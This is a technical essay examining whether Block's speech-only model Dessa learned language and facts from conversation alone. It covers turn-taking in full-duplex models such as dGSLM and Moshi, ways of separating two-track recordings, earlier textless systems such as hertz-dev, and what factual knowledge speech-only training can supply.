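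This is strong evidence that a child's home contains enough speech for a model to learn thousands of word forms, but the model did not learn from raw sound. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud, which removed the noise and much of the variation in pronunciation. Training also required about 25 to 30 passes over the material. The timing matched closely partly because the researchers adjusted the amount of replay and two other training settings for each child.

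The standard for learning a word was also lower for the model than for the child. A child was credited with the words its parents reported it understood, while the model was credited with a word if it could confidently predict the word's sounds in context on at least 15 occasions. It could do this without connecting the word to what it referred to.

### What children have besides sound

Children can connect words to what they see. Räsänen describes models that learn from spoken descriptions paired with photographs. Such a model encodes the speech and the image separately, and training moves the encodings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Over many examples, the model associates the sound of "dog" with dogs because the photographs described with that word have dogs in common. Nobody has to mark where the word begins or which part of the picture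 it refers to.

When researchers trained a model on speech alone and then added images, it learned words much faster and began to connect them to objects, which it had not done with speech alone. In a later simulation, Räsänen and a colleague limited how often the model heard common objects named, to match estimates of what infants experience over two to six months. It still learned some words and their meanings, provided it had trained on speech alone first.

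Many of these experiments relied on spoken captions that describe a picture far more closely than parents describe a room. Models that learn from still photographs are also poor at verbs, since a photograph rarely makes an action clear. Still, the experiments suggest one reason a child needs fewer words than Dessa, which had no images to learn from. Dessa could learn from recordings that people pour and drink coffee, but not what coffee looks like.

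Frank also suggests that the gap between children and language models may exist because evolution gave the brain some knowledge of objects and people, or a structure that makes learning faster. Block says Dessa started from scratch, although its designers' choices about the encoder and network could have given it a little of the same help.

Children also take part in the conversations they learn from, and adults often simplify their speech for them. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes research on how pointing, crawling and babbling create opportunities to learn. A child who points at a cup may prompt a parent to name it while the child is paying attention to it. Dessa's recordings include people asking questions and correcting each other, so a model can learn what those exchanges sound like. But the conversations were recorded before training began,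 so Dessa could not ask the speakers what a word meant.

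## Learning when to speak from recorded conversations

Recorded conversations contain many examples of when people speak, wait and interrupt, although a model can't interact with them. The most useful recordings keep each speaker on a separate track, because they let a model learn what one person does at every moment while the other is talking.

### Predicting two speakers at once

A full-duplex model works with two streams of sound, its own speech and the user's, divided into frames that line up in time. Let a_t be the units for the model's speech in frame t, and b_t the units for the user's. During training, both come from a recorded conversation in which one of the speakers stands in for the model. The model learns to predict

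p(a_t, b_t | a_1, b_1, …, a_(t−1), b_(t−1))

In a live conversation, the model picks a_t according to its predictions and plays the sound. It discards its prediction of b_t because the microphone supplies what the user actually said. Both streams become part of the history for the next frame. Silence has units too, so the model produces a unit in every frame, even while it is only listening.

Suppose a user is telling a story and pauses after "so I called my sister". With frames of 80 milliseconds, the next two seconds might go like this:

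| Frames | Time | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0–0.56 s | "called my sister" | Silence |
| 8–12 | 0.56–0.96 s | Silence | Silence |
| 13–16 | 0.96–1.28 s | Silence | "yeah" |
| 17 | 1.28–1.36 s | Starts "and" | End of "yeah" |
| 18–25 | 1.36–2.00 s | "and she said no" | Silence |

During the first seven frames, the user is mid-sentence. Listeners in the training recordings were usually silent at such moments, so the model gives silence a probability close to 1. When the user stops, the model has to allow for both a finished turn and a pause. A pause is more likely because the user's pitch stayed level and people who mention calling someone usually go on to say what happened.

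By frame 13, the model might give silence a probability of 0.70, the first sound of "yeah" 0.25 and the start of a longer reply 0.05. It picks at random in those proportions, and this time it picks the first sound of "yeah". Once that sound is in the history, the rest of the word becomes very likely. The two voices overlap briefly in frame 17. From frame 18, the user's new words make silence the most likely choice again. If the user had asked "should I call my sister?", a longer reply would have been much more likely in frame 13.

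The model has no separate rule for deciding whose turn it is. A rule such as replying after 0.7 seconds of silence would work badly. In the telephone calls that Nguyen and colleagues used to test their 2022 model, silences averaged about 0.8 seconds within one person's turn and about 0.6 seconds between speakers. A system that waited for a long silence would tend to interrupt people who had paused to think and respond late to people who had finished speaking.

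Choosing afresh in every frame has a drawback, because small errors add up. A one-minute story contains 750 frames. If the model had a probability of only 0.001 of starting to talk in each one, the probability that it would interrupt at least once would be

1 − 0.999^750 ≈ 0.53

### Simulating telephone calls with dGSLM

Nguyen and colleagues trained their model, dGSLM, on the Fisher collection, which contains more than 16,000 English telephone calls of about ten minutes each. They also trained their own HuBERT encoder on the calls, which made it better at telephone speech than the public version trained on audiobooks, but much worse at audiobooks. When one person spoke all three words in the ABX test, its error rate on telephone speech was 5.5 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for the public version. On audiobooks, its error rate was 11.2 percent, compared with 4.0 percent.

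The sequence model has two copies of the same network, one for each caller. In the upper layers, each copy can also use the other caller's history through a mechanism called cross-attention. Nguyen and colleagues trained a version without this link to find out how much it mattered.

HuBERT produces 50 units per second, and many repeat the unit before, so a model can make good predictions by guessing that nothing will change. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained dGSLM to predict a unit only where it differs from the previous one, and to predict how long the new unit will last. The sequence 17, 17, 17, 62 becomes "17 for three frames, then 62". With these changes, dGSLM correctly predicted 54 percent of new units, up from 36 percent.

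To test dGSLM's timing, the researchers gave it 30-second openings from 117 calls held out of training, and it continued both sides of each call for 90 seconds. A program then measured pauses (silences within one person's turn), gaps (silences between speakers) and overlaps (both people speaking at once). In a separate test, people rated 20-second continuations from 1 to 5, giving one score for natural interaction and expression and another for meaning.

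For comparison, the researchers built a chain from a speech recogniser, a text model trained on transcripts of the calls, and Google's speech synthesiser.

| | Pauses per minute | Gaps per minute | Overlaps per minute | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls | 5.5 s | 4.4 s | 3.6 s | 4.23 | 4.21 |
| dGSLM | 3.6 s | 2.9 s | 5.8 s | 3.70 | 2.48 |
| dGSLM without the link | 13.8 s | 10.7 s | 6.1 s | 2.25 | 1.70 |
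| Chain | 0.0 s | 5.3 s | 0.0 s | 2.38 | 2.70 |

Without the link, the two simulated callers often talked over each other or both fell silent. With it, dGSLM came much closer to real conversation, though its callers still overlapped too much and spoke too fast, at 212 words per minute compared with 181 in real calls. They laughed 3.6 times per minute, as often as the real callers, while the chain produced no laughter. dGSLM also tended to continue a call in the style of its opening, so a call that began with many overlaps usually continued with many.

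The ratings for meaning were much worse. The chain scored slightly higher than dGSLM, but the difference was smaller than the margins of error, and both scored far below the real calls. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that dGSLM's units were too fine-grained and its training data too small. The Fisher calls contain about 12 million words, roughly as many as an average American child hears in two and a half years.

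A model can therefore learn convincing timing from far less speech than it needs to learn to say things that make sense. The well-timed laughter and backchannels in Block's recordings are consistent with Dessa having learned from sound alone, but they are weak evidence of how much language it learned.

### How Moshi holds live conversations

Kyutai's Moshi made live full-duplex conversation possible in 2024, but it relied heavily on text. According to the *Moshi* paper, Kyutai started from Helium, a language model with 7 billion weights that it had trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English text. Moshi handles 17 parallel streams in each 80-millisecond frame. Eight carry the units for its own speech, eight carry those for the user's speech, and one carries text.

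The text stream, which Kyutai calls Inner Monologue, contains the words Moshi is saying. Within each frame, Moshi predicts the text before the sound, so the text can guide the speech. There are fewer words than frames, so about 65 percent of positions in this stream hold a filler marker. Moshi does not transcribe the user's speech, partly because Kyutai thought this would be hard to do live.

To measure the benefit of the text stream, Kyutai had versions of the model with and without it continue three-second recordings, then transcribed the results. The continuations averaged 1,920 characters with the text stream and 602 without it. Kyutai notes that weak models typically fall silent. The wording was also more predictable with the text stream, as measured by a separate language model. Both versions had started from Helium, so the text stream helped greatly even though the model had already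 learned language from text. Block says that Dessa has neither a text stream nor text pretraining.

Moshi learned to handle two speakers gradually. Kyutai first trained it on 7 million hours of audio with all the speakers on one track, along with automatic transcripts. Half of the training in this stage used text alone, to keep the model from forgetting what Helium had learned. Kyutai then used software to split the same recordings into two tracks, before training Moshi on the Fisher calls. In the last stage, Moshi learned to be an assistant from more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation scripted by a version of Helium. The Fisher calls were the only real two-track conversations used in training, and they had about 0.03 percent as much audio as the first stage.

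Moshi responds after about 200 milliseconds in practice. The theoretical minimum is 160 milliseconds, which is one frame to collect the user's sound plus one frame of delay between Moshi's semantic and acoustic units. Kyutai cites a study of ten languages in which people took 230 milliseconds on average to respond to each other, so Moshi is fast enough for natural conversation.

In live use, the microphone may also pick up the model's own voice, which never happens in a simulation. Kyutai trained Moshi for this by sometimes adding a quieter copy of Moshi's speech to the user's track, delayed by 100 to 500 milliseconds. Without such training, a model might respond to its own echo as if the user were interrupting.

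Kyutai also compared Moshi's timing with dGSLM's by having Moshi simulate both sides of a call. The results depended on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, the model picks units in proportion to their probabilities, and at lower temperatures it picks the most probable ones more often. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the transcript, so more predictable wording has a lower value.

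| | Pauses per minute | Gaps per minute | Overlaps per minute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, temperature 0.8 | 13.2 s | 12.5 s | 1.2 s | 41.9 |
| Moshi, temperature 0.9 | 9.1 s | 7.5 s | 2.2 s | 56.7 |
| Moshi, temperature 1.0 | 7.0 s | 4.5 s | 4.1 s | 79.3 |
| Real calls | 6.4 s | 4.2 s | 3.3 s | 59.6 |

At a temperature of 0.8, Moshi's words were the most predictable, but its speakers were silent for much longer than people are. This is probably because silence is often the likeliest next choice, and a low temperature makes it even more likely to be chosen. At 1.0, the timing was close to that of real calls, but the wording was less predictable. A developer who uses a single temperature has to compromise between sensible words and natural timing.

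The figures Kyutai's comparison gives for dGSLM, a perplexity of 195.9 and long silences, come from the version without the link between speakers. That version had the lowest perplexity of Nguyen and colleagues' models in this test but the worst timing. The full dGSLM had much better timing but a perplexity of 605.8. Moshi's advantage over the full version is therefore larger in language and smaller in timing than Kyutai's comparison suggests.

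### Finding and separating two-track recordings

Telephone calls are easy to record on two tracks because each caller has a separate microphone and line. Most other recordings of conversation combine everyone in a single sound wave, as the voice company MetaVoice (2025) points out. Apart from Fisher, Kyutai gathered only 170 hours of conversation with separate tracks. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026) cites a dataset of 280 hours. Even Fisher's 2,000 hours are only about 0.14 percent of the 1.4 million hours in the low estimate for Dessa's training speech.

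Developers can try to recover separate tracks from mixed recordings. One method is diarisation, in which software identifies who is speaking at each moment. For Moshi, Kyutai used the diarisation program PyAnnote and picked one speaker at random from each recording. Kyutai then put the audio from when that speaker was talking on one track and everything else on the other.

This method fails when people talk at the same time. Suppose Ben says "yeah" while Ana is telling a story. If Kyutai picks Ana, the software moves that whole stretch of sound, including Ben's "yeah", to her track and leaves his silent. *Moshi* acknowledges that the resulting tracks never overlap, and that the track of the person who isn't talking contains no sound, not even breathing or background noise. A model trained only on such tracks would learn that people never speak at once. Kyutai later used the Fisher calls to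 correct this.

Diarisation can also attribute speech to the wrong person. If Ana asks a question and it labels Ben's answer as hers, the model may learn to answer its own questions. Source separation software tries to split overlapping voices into separate tracks. This can preserve Ben's "yeah", but it may leave traces of Ana's voice on his track or remove a quiet laugh as noise. MetaVoice reports progress in separating conversations on a large scale.

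These errors matter especially for a model like Dessa, because Block emphasises backchannels and laughter in the middle of a sentence. These sounds are short, often quiet, and likely to overlap with someone else's speech, so they are among those a separation program is most likely to lose.

Block has not disclosed where its training recordings came from or whether they had separate tracks. The synchronised tracks on its project page belong to the demonstrations, so they are not evidence about the training recordings. Block may have had access to a very large private collection of calls, or it may have separated mixed recordings. It could also have used Moshi's approach of learning language mainly from mixed recordings and timing from a smaller two-track collection.

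Programs for diarisation and source separation are usually pretrained models. If Block used one to prepare its data, Dessa would depend on that model indirectly, as Mimi depends on WavLM.

### Full-duplex systems in 2026

Most recent full-duplex systems still use text. BayLing-Duplex, from June 2026, builds on GLM-4-Voice, a speech model with a text language model at its centre. It puts the user's speech, its written reply and its spoken reply in one sequence, alternating between short blocks of each. Four special markers track the state of the conversation. Its designers added no other parts, so developers can apply the method to other language models and run the resulting models on standard software.

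*PersonaPlex* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that can be controlled with a written description of its role and a sample of the voice it should use. NVIDIA presents this as an improvement on earlier full-duplex models such as Moshi, which kept to one voice and role. F-Actor, a system by Züfle and colleagues, lets a developer specify how it backchannels and interrupts, and which speaker starts the conversation.

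Developers can also use text models to ease the shortage of recordings. For PersonaPlex, text language models wrote the training conversations and speech synthesisers voiced them. This lets developers put each speaker on a separate track from the start. But the timing comes from a script and a synthesiser rather than from two people reacting to each other. For example, when Kyutai generated scripts for Moshi's final training stage, it instructed the language model to include backchannels. If Block's account is accurate, Dessa learned backchannels only from people who used them spontaneously, which may help explain why its responses seem natural.

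Even a project with many real conversations may still use text. Josh Talks, for example, gave its Hindi adaptation of Moshi a new text vocabulary of 32,000 entries.

### Testing turn-taking

Full-Duplex-Bench, introduced in 2025, provides a common test for such systems. Its first version has 727 recordings of a user, covering four situations.

| Situation | What the user does | What a good system does |
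|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops briefly, then continues | Waits |
| Backchannel | Talks at length | Says "yeah" or similar without taking over |
| Turn-taking | Finishes speaking | Replies promptly |
| Interruption | Starts talking over the system | Stops and responds to the new words |

A researcher plays each recording to the system and saves its response on a separate track, synchronised with the user's. The researcher can then tell from the timing whether the system interrupted, waited or replied late. After an interruption, a system may respond quickly but ignore what the user said, so the benchmark also includes a judge's assessment of these replies.

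The four results have to be read together because a system that never speaks would handle every pause perfectly but fail at turn-taking. A system that replies after any short silence would do well at turn-taking but interrupt people who had only paused.

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* collects 7,997 responses from 11 runs of seven systems, including PersonaPlex. Some runs differ only in the voice sample, the instructions or the model's weights, so researchers can measure how each affects turn-taking. *DuplexAct-Bench* lists later versions of the benchmark, which cover overlapping speech and the use of software tools while a user hesitates or corrects themselves.

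These tests cannot fully replace a live conversation. A person who is interrupted at a bad moment may stop, repeat something or become annoyed, but a recording continues. The tests would still suit Dessa, because they don't require a system to produce text. A separate speech recogniser can transcribe Dessa's replies afterwards.

### Whether Dessa is the first of its kind

Block claims that Dessa is the first model to learn only from speech and hold realistic, live conversations with people.

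dGSLM comes close to meeting the first condition. Its sequence model learned from whole calls without transcripts. However, Nguyen and colleagues mention that they used Fisher's transcripts to find the stretches of speech on which they trained the encoder and the decoder. They also selected clear speakers for the decoder with the help of a program that recognises speech sounds. These are minor uses of text, and dGSLM never learned from the words themselves. It clearly fails the second condition, because it could not talk live.

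Moshi meets the second condition but not the first. Kyutai also trained a version from random weights on audio alone and tested it on words, grammar and stories. But that version learned from recordings with all the speakers on one track, so it had not learned to listen to a user while speaking.

*Real-Time Textless Dialogue Generation* (2025) comes closer to Block's description. It introduced RTTL-DG, a model that processes speech as it arrives, responds with little delay and handles interruptions and overlap. The paper reports that the model's conversations were more natural and interactive, but a textless model may still use a pretrained speech encoder, and people may not find a long conversation with it realistic.

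The most serious challenge to Block's claim is hertz-dev, which Standard Intelligence, then a team of four in San Francisco, released in 2024. It has 8.5 billion weights and, according to Standard Intelligence, was trained on 20 million hours of audio. An encoder turns each 125-millisecond frame of sound into a list of 32 numbers. The first 32 layers of the main network predict a 15-bit summary of the next frame, intended to capture its speech sounds. The last eight layers use that summary to predict the full list of numbers, which a decoder turns into sound. Standard Intelligence measured an average delay of 120 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card.

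The model's main version started with some weights from a text language model, according to Standard Intelligence's *Introducing hertz-dev*. The company also published a version without those weights, also trained on 500 billion items of audio, or about 17 million hours at eight items per second. A later edition of the release describes this version's weights as "initialized randomly and fully trained on audio latents". A conversational speech model without text-initialised weights therefore existed two years before Dessa.

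It is less clear whether this version could hold a conversation. Standard Intelligence trained for two speakers in a later stage. It lists the two-speaker versions but does not say whether they started from the text model or from random weights. It also does not explain how it taught the 15-bit summary to focus on speech sounds. It may have used labels from transcripts, which would break Block's rule against text.

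There is also little evidence of how well any version of hertz-dev conversed. The release includes several short samples and one recording of a live conversation with a person. Standard Intelligence writes that its method "effectively learns linguistics" with or without a text model, but gives no listener ratings and no scores for language or turn-taking. The company called its programs for live conversation experimental. It also planned a larger model with better coherence, which suggests it considered coherence a weakness.

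| System | Live conversation | Learned only from speech | Evidence of realistic conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | No | Nearly | Natural timing but little meaning |
| Moshi | Yes | No | Natural timing and fluent speech |
| RTTL-DG | Designed for it | Described as textless | Favourable results in its own paper |
| hertz-dev, text-model start | Yes, if the two-speaker version used this start | No | Short samples |
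| hertz-dev, random start | Unclear | Possibly | No separate results |
| Dessa | Yes | Claimed | Selected recordings |

So Block's claim depends largely on the word "realistic", which has no agreed standard. Dessa was not the first textless model of conversation, and it may not have been the first to talk live. It could still be the first to do so convincingly, and none of these earlier systems clearly meets all three conditions. Because hertz-dev's weights are public, researchers could run the same turn-taking tests on it and Dessa and ask people to rate conversations with both.

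## What facts can be learned from talk alone

Conversations often touch on a film, a city or a public figure, and a sensible reply depends on knowing something about it. Block writes that Dessa "knows a surprising amount" for a model that learned all its facts from sound. The public evidence for this is a handful of recordings.

### The film, the video game and the guessing game

In one recording on the project page, a person can't remember the title of a film and Dessa supplies it. Dessa has to connect the person's words to the sound of a title that nobody has mentioned. But the exchange suits a model trained on conversation, because people often forget titles and their friends supply them. The training recordings may therefore contain many such moments, perhaps some about the same film.

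In a clip about video games, Dessa names a game from the Zelda series. Nintendo has published Zelda games since 1986 and players often talk about them, so their names are widely known. Naming a game also takes less knowledge than answering a question about it.

In a guessing game Caffier describes, a Block intern thought of everyday objects, and Dessa identified two in a row on its first try, so it can connect a description with the word for a familiar thing. How impressive this is depends on how much the clues gave away. Dessa then kept guessing after the intern said it had won. It had already found the right word, so the mistake suggests a failure to use what the intern had just said rather than a gap in its knowledge.

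Three correct answers are too few to measure Dessa's knowledge. A model that knew only 37 percent of the answers would get three randomly chosen questions all right about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Block did not pick the clips at random, so Dessa's three successes are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

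### How a fact gets into the model

A model that predicts units stores facts in the same weights it uses for prediction, and it learns a fact when doing so makes the next sound easier to predict. For example, before the model has learned who directed *Jaws*, hundreds of names could follow "by" in the sentence "Jaws was directed by Steven Spielberg". The first sound of "Steven" might get a probability of 0.002, for a penalty of 6.2. After the model has learned the fact, the probability might be 0.5 and the penalty 0.7. The same weights can then supply the name when somebody asks who directed the film.

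Knowing the fact helps the model predict only a small part of the sentence. After "Steven Sp", the model can complete the name because it has heard it before, whether or not it knows anything about *Jaws*. At 12 to 25 units per word, the six-word sentence is 72 to 150 units long, and the fact mainly affects the first few units of "Steven". In text, the fact mainly affects one of about eight items. A speech model therefore has to find the useful signal among many more predictions about pronunciation and timing.

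A model rarely learns a fact from one mention. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a text model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. To test whether exposure was the cause, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

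BLOOM's accuracy rose roughly 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. Dessa's training data has 200 to 900 times fewer words than that of current text models. If a fact comes up equally often per word in speech and text, 10,000 mentions in a text model's data would correspond to between 11 and 50 in Dessa's. On BLOOM's curve, accuracy would drop from about 55 percent to between 25 and 32 percent. This estimate is rough because the curve describes a single text model and counts documents instead of mentions, so it mainly shows that the loss could be large.

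Varied wording also helps a model learn facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained text models on biographies of invented people, then tested whether the models could answer questions such as where a person was born. When each person had one biography, repeated word for word, the models could recite it but answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, the models answered more than 90 percent. A model trained on only one wording of a fact may be able to reproduce it only when given the same opening words.

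Conversation has an advantage for learning facts because people seldom phrase something the same way twice. One person says that Spielberg made *Jaws*, another asks whether *Jaws* was his first big film, and a third complains that he has never made anything as good. These mentions give a model several ways to connect the film with its director.

### One name, many pronunciations

A speech model can learn from all those mentions only if it treats them as being about the same film and the same person. Every spoken word varies in sound, and some names also have more than one common pronunciation. English speakers say "Nietzsche" as both "neech-uh" and "neech-ee". If a model treated ten pronunciations as ten unrelated names, a fact with 1,000 mentions would be as hard to learn as one with 100. But the model can link the pronunciations, given enough examples of each, because people say similar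 things about Nietzsche however they pronounce his name.

Speech can also lack cues that writing provides. A capital letter distinguishes "Jaws" the film from "jaws" the body part in writing, but a listener has to rely on the context of the conversation. Conversely, a name such as Tchaikovsky has several spellings in text but sounds much the same however it is spelled.

Even a model that has stored a fact can have difficulty connecting it to a spoken name. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, which started from the text model Llama 2 and was trained on sequences mixing written words with HuBERT's speech units. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Italy is" in writing and in synthetic speech, and it completed both in writing.

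To find where the model retrieved the fact, they ran each prompt three times. First, they recorded the model's internal states as it answered normally. Second, they added noise to the subject, here "Italy", which made the right answer less likely. Third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. The effect of that state is

effect = p(answer, one state restored) − p(answer, noise only)

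A large effect means the state carries information the model needs to recall the fact. With written prompts, the large effects were concentrated around the subject, as in ordinary text models. With spoken prompts, the effects appeared in some of the same places but were much weaker and more spread out.

The cause is uncertain. The synthetic speech may have been part of it, since a small speech recogniser got 19 percent of the words in the prompts wrong. Modica and colleagues also suspect that SpiritLM's internal states for speech did not match those for text closely enough. If Dessa learned every fact from sound, as Block says, it would not have that mismatch, but it would also lack the facts that SpiritLM got from Llama 2.

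### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that their models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after about 100 exposures. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If Dessa has several billion weights, it probably didn't hear enough facts often enough to fill that capacity.

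However, other material in the training data can reduce how many facts a model stores. When seven eighths of the training text was filler, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even with 100 exposures to each fact. Much of conversation is also filler, such as greetings, dinner plans and stories about colleagues, but it is more predictable than the filler in the experiment, so the loss may be smaller.

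Shrinking a model to fit a laptop can remove knowledge too. *Moshi* reports that its model scored 49.7 percent on MMLU, a written multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects, where guessing would score 25. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two lowered the score to 47.6 percent. Using half a byte lowered it to about 40 or 42 percent, depending on the method, while automatic measures of sound quality barely changed. Block has not said whether it compressed Dessa to run on a MacBook. If it did, the laptop version could have noticeably less knowledge than the original and still sound as good.

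### What existing models score on spoken questions

Researchers mostly test speech models' factual knowledge with three sets of questions. Llama Questions has 300 general questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Web Questions comes from queries people typed into a search engine, such as "Who did Shaq first play for?", and TriviaQA comes from quizzes. A speech synthesiser reads each question aloud to the model. The table below shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. All the models answer in speech except Helium, the text model behind Moshi, which reads the questions and writes its answers.

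| Model | Use of text | Llama Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | None | 4.0 | 1.5 | – |
| AudioLM | None | 7.0 | 2.3 | – |
| TWIST, 7 billion weights | Starting weights | 0.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Moshi without predicted text | Text-trained base | 21.0 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Moshi | Text-trained base and predicted text | 62.3 | 26.6 | 22.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Text-trained base and predicted text | 65.7 | 38.3 | 43.2 |
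| MOSS-Speech | Text-trained base | 63.7 | 36.7 | 28.8 |
| Helium | Text only | 75.0 | 32.3 | 56.4 |

The figures for GLM-4-Voice and MOSS-Speech come from *MOSS-Speech* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Moshi*. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) points out that research groups use different synthesisers and settings to read the questions aloud, which makes comparisons between their models unfair. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but the differences between the speech-only models and the best text-based ones are far too large for this to explain.

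GSLM and AudioLM were trained most like Dessa, and they answered almost nothing correctly. But they probably learned from far less speech, and as base models they may not have been producing answers at all. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how a much larger model trained on conversation would do.

Moshi's two rows show that predicting text alongside the sound nearly tripled its accuracy on all three tests, probably because Helium had learned its facts from text. By predicting "Paris" as text first, Moshi can use the connections Helium formed between "France" and "Paris", and then only has to pronounce the word.

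Dessa could score higher or lower than the 21 percent that Moshi scored on Llama Questions without predicted text. It could score lower because that version of Moshi still has a text-trained base, which may account for some of its correct answers. Kyutai also trained Moshi to act as an assistant, using conversations scripted by a text model, which would make it more likely to respond to a question with an answer. Dessa could score higher because Moshi's facts were attached to written words that this version could not easily access, while Dessa would have attached its facts to sounds from the start. Speech units have also improved since Moshi was released in 2024.

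Later work separates the effect of answering without text from the effect of learning without it. MOSS-Speech answers spoken questions in speech without producing text in between, yet it scored about three times as high as Moshi did without predicted text on Llama Questions and four times as high on the other two. Zhao and colleagues built it from Qwen3-8B, a text model, and kept that model's weights fixed during the first stage of speech training to preserve its knowledge. A model that learned facts from text can thus speak them quite well without writing them first, and the harder problem for Dessa is learning them from speech.

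Saying a fact also seems harder than writing it. When MOSS-Speech answered the same spoken questions in text, its scores rose to 77.3 percent on Llama Questions, 45.9 on Web Questions and 45.2 on TriviaQA. *DiffuSpeech* (2026) describes another text-based model with a similar gap, averaging 57.6 percent in writing and 50.6 in speech over four tests. A model that gives a wrong spoken answer may therefore have learned the fact but failed to say it.

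Phrasing is another source of error. Kyutai found that Moshi scored so far below Helium on TriviaQA partly because it struggled with questions several sentences long and with unusual constructions, such as "On the human body, a keloid is a type of what?" People rarely talk like this, and Kyutai's final training used conversational speech. Dessa would probably have the same difficulty, and might do better with "What's a keloid?", which tests the same fact.

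Story tests can't replace tests of factual knowledge. On the harder version of StoryCloze, the largest speech-only model that Higuchi and colleagues trained scored 63.2 percent, the same as MOSS-Speech, which can use a text model's knowledge. Choosing a sensible ending evidently requires little of that knowledge. Ramapuram and colleagues, who ran the only other speech-only project of comparable size, describe extracting general knowledge from speech as "highly resource-intensive".

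### What people write down but seldom say

Facts about many subjects come up less often in speech than in text, contrary to the assumption behind the estimate based on BLOOM. *Vocabulary Simplification for Children* (Hayes and Ahrens, 1988) compared how often rare words occur in different kinds of speech and writing, counting a word as rare if it was outside the 10,000 most common in English.

| Source | Rare words per 1,000 |
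|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific articles | 128.0 |
| Newspapers | 68.3 |
| Books for adults | 52.7 |
| Children's books | 30.9 |
| Expert witnesses in court | 28.4 |
| Prime-time television for adults | 22.7 |
| College graduates talking with friends or spouses | 17.3 |

Even children's books had nearly twice as many rare words as conversation between educated adults, and books for adults had about three times as many. If Dessa was trained on 200 to 900 times fewer words than a text model, and the text resembles books for adults, it was trained on roughly 600 to 2,700 times fewer rare words. The rare-word figures are nearly 40 years old, and the true ratio also depends on where Block's recordings came from, since a podcast about chemistry would have more rare words than a chat over dinner.

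Rare words are only a rough guide to facts, but developers report the same problem. Zhao and colleagues had about 4 million hours of real speech from podcasts and videos but considered natural speech too low in knowledge, so they added 142,000 hours of a synthesiser reading educational web pages aloud. Block could not have done the same without using text.

Speakers also leave out what they both already know. Two colleagues can discuss "the thing with the Denver office" for ten minutes without explaining what happened. A model trained on the recording learns how people talk about a problem at work but little about the problem itself.

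A speech-only model should learn common facts best, such as the capital of France, the plots of famous films or what people use an umbrella for. These come up thousands of times in millions of hours of speech, in many wordings. Rare facts, such as the birthplace of a minor composer, may come up once or never.

A model could learn some spelling from audio, because people spell out names and email addresses over the telephone. It could learn that the spoken letters S-M-I-T-H go with the name "Smith". It would have more trouble with the silent "k" in "knight", which people seldom discuss. Since Dessa neither reads nor writes, spelling would matter only when a user asked about it.

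Mathematical notation loses information when people read it aloud. "X squared plus one over two" can mean (x² + 1)/2 or x² + 1/2, which equal 5 and 9.5 when x is 3. A pause might separate the two, but speakers don't mark it consistently. Computer code loses even more, because its meaning can depend on brackets, punctuation and indentation that programmers rarely say. When Zhao and colleagues turned written questions and answers into speech, they reworded formulas and tables and dropped long passages of code and dense mathematics as unsuitable. Dessa could learn what programmers say about code, such as that a bug took all night to find, without learning to write a working program.

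Audio can convey a long argument, since the argument consists of ordinary words. Lectures and court hearings contain arguments that build over an hour. In conversation, though, people interrupt, change the subject and rely on each other to fill in steps. Sequence length is also a handicap, since a 50-minute lecture takes up 37,500 frames at 12.5 frames per second.

### Knowledge from writing, passed on in speech

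The contrast between speech and writing may be too sharp, because people talk about what they read. Someone reads a biography of Napoleon and tells a friend about his exile, or a podcast host summarises a newspaper article. Millions of hours of audio could therefore expose a model to a good deal of history, science and news that the speakers originally found in print.

This is true, and it probably explains much of what Dessa knows about the wider world. It also makes Dessa poor evidence about whether a model could acquire such knowledge in a society without writing. But it does not undermine Block's claim, which is about the model's training data. A child who hears about Napoleon before learning to read has also learned about him from speech alone.

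Retelling also loses information, because speakers pass on the surprising parts and drop the details. An article that reports a 12 percent fall in heart disease among people who drink three cups of coffee a day becomes "apparently coffee's good for you". Most books in a university library never come up in conversation, though a popular book may come up in thousands. Speech about written material therefore helps a model learn common facts much more than rare ones. Retelling also spreads mistakes, and a popular misconception may be more frequent in conversation than the correction.

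Recordings can also contain written text read aloud, such as a presenter's script or a language model's output read by a synthetic voice in an online video. Block describes its data as "nothing but human conversation", which should exclude both, but it has not explained how it filtered the recordings. Even a small share of scripted speech could supply a disproportionate number of facts.

### An experiment to measure learning efficiency

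To answer Block's question about how efficiently models learn facts from speech, researchers would need to give two models the same conversations, one as sound and the other as transcripts. Higuchi and colleagues compared language skills this way, and the method would work for facts too. Comparing Dessa with ChatGPT would not be a fair test, because the two learned from different material.

Suppose a team has a million hours of recorded conversation, containing about 9 billion words. It would first transcribe everything automatically and have people correct a sample, paying particular attention to names, which recognisers often get wrong. It would then train three models of equal size from random weights:

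- The audio model learns from the original recordings.
- The transcript model learns from the written words.
- The clean-speech model learns from a single synthetic voice reading the transcripts.

The clean-speech model helps explain any gap between the other two. If it does much better than the audio model, noise and variation between speakers are probably the main obstacles. If it does no better, the problem is more likely sequence length or the lack of clear word boundaries.

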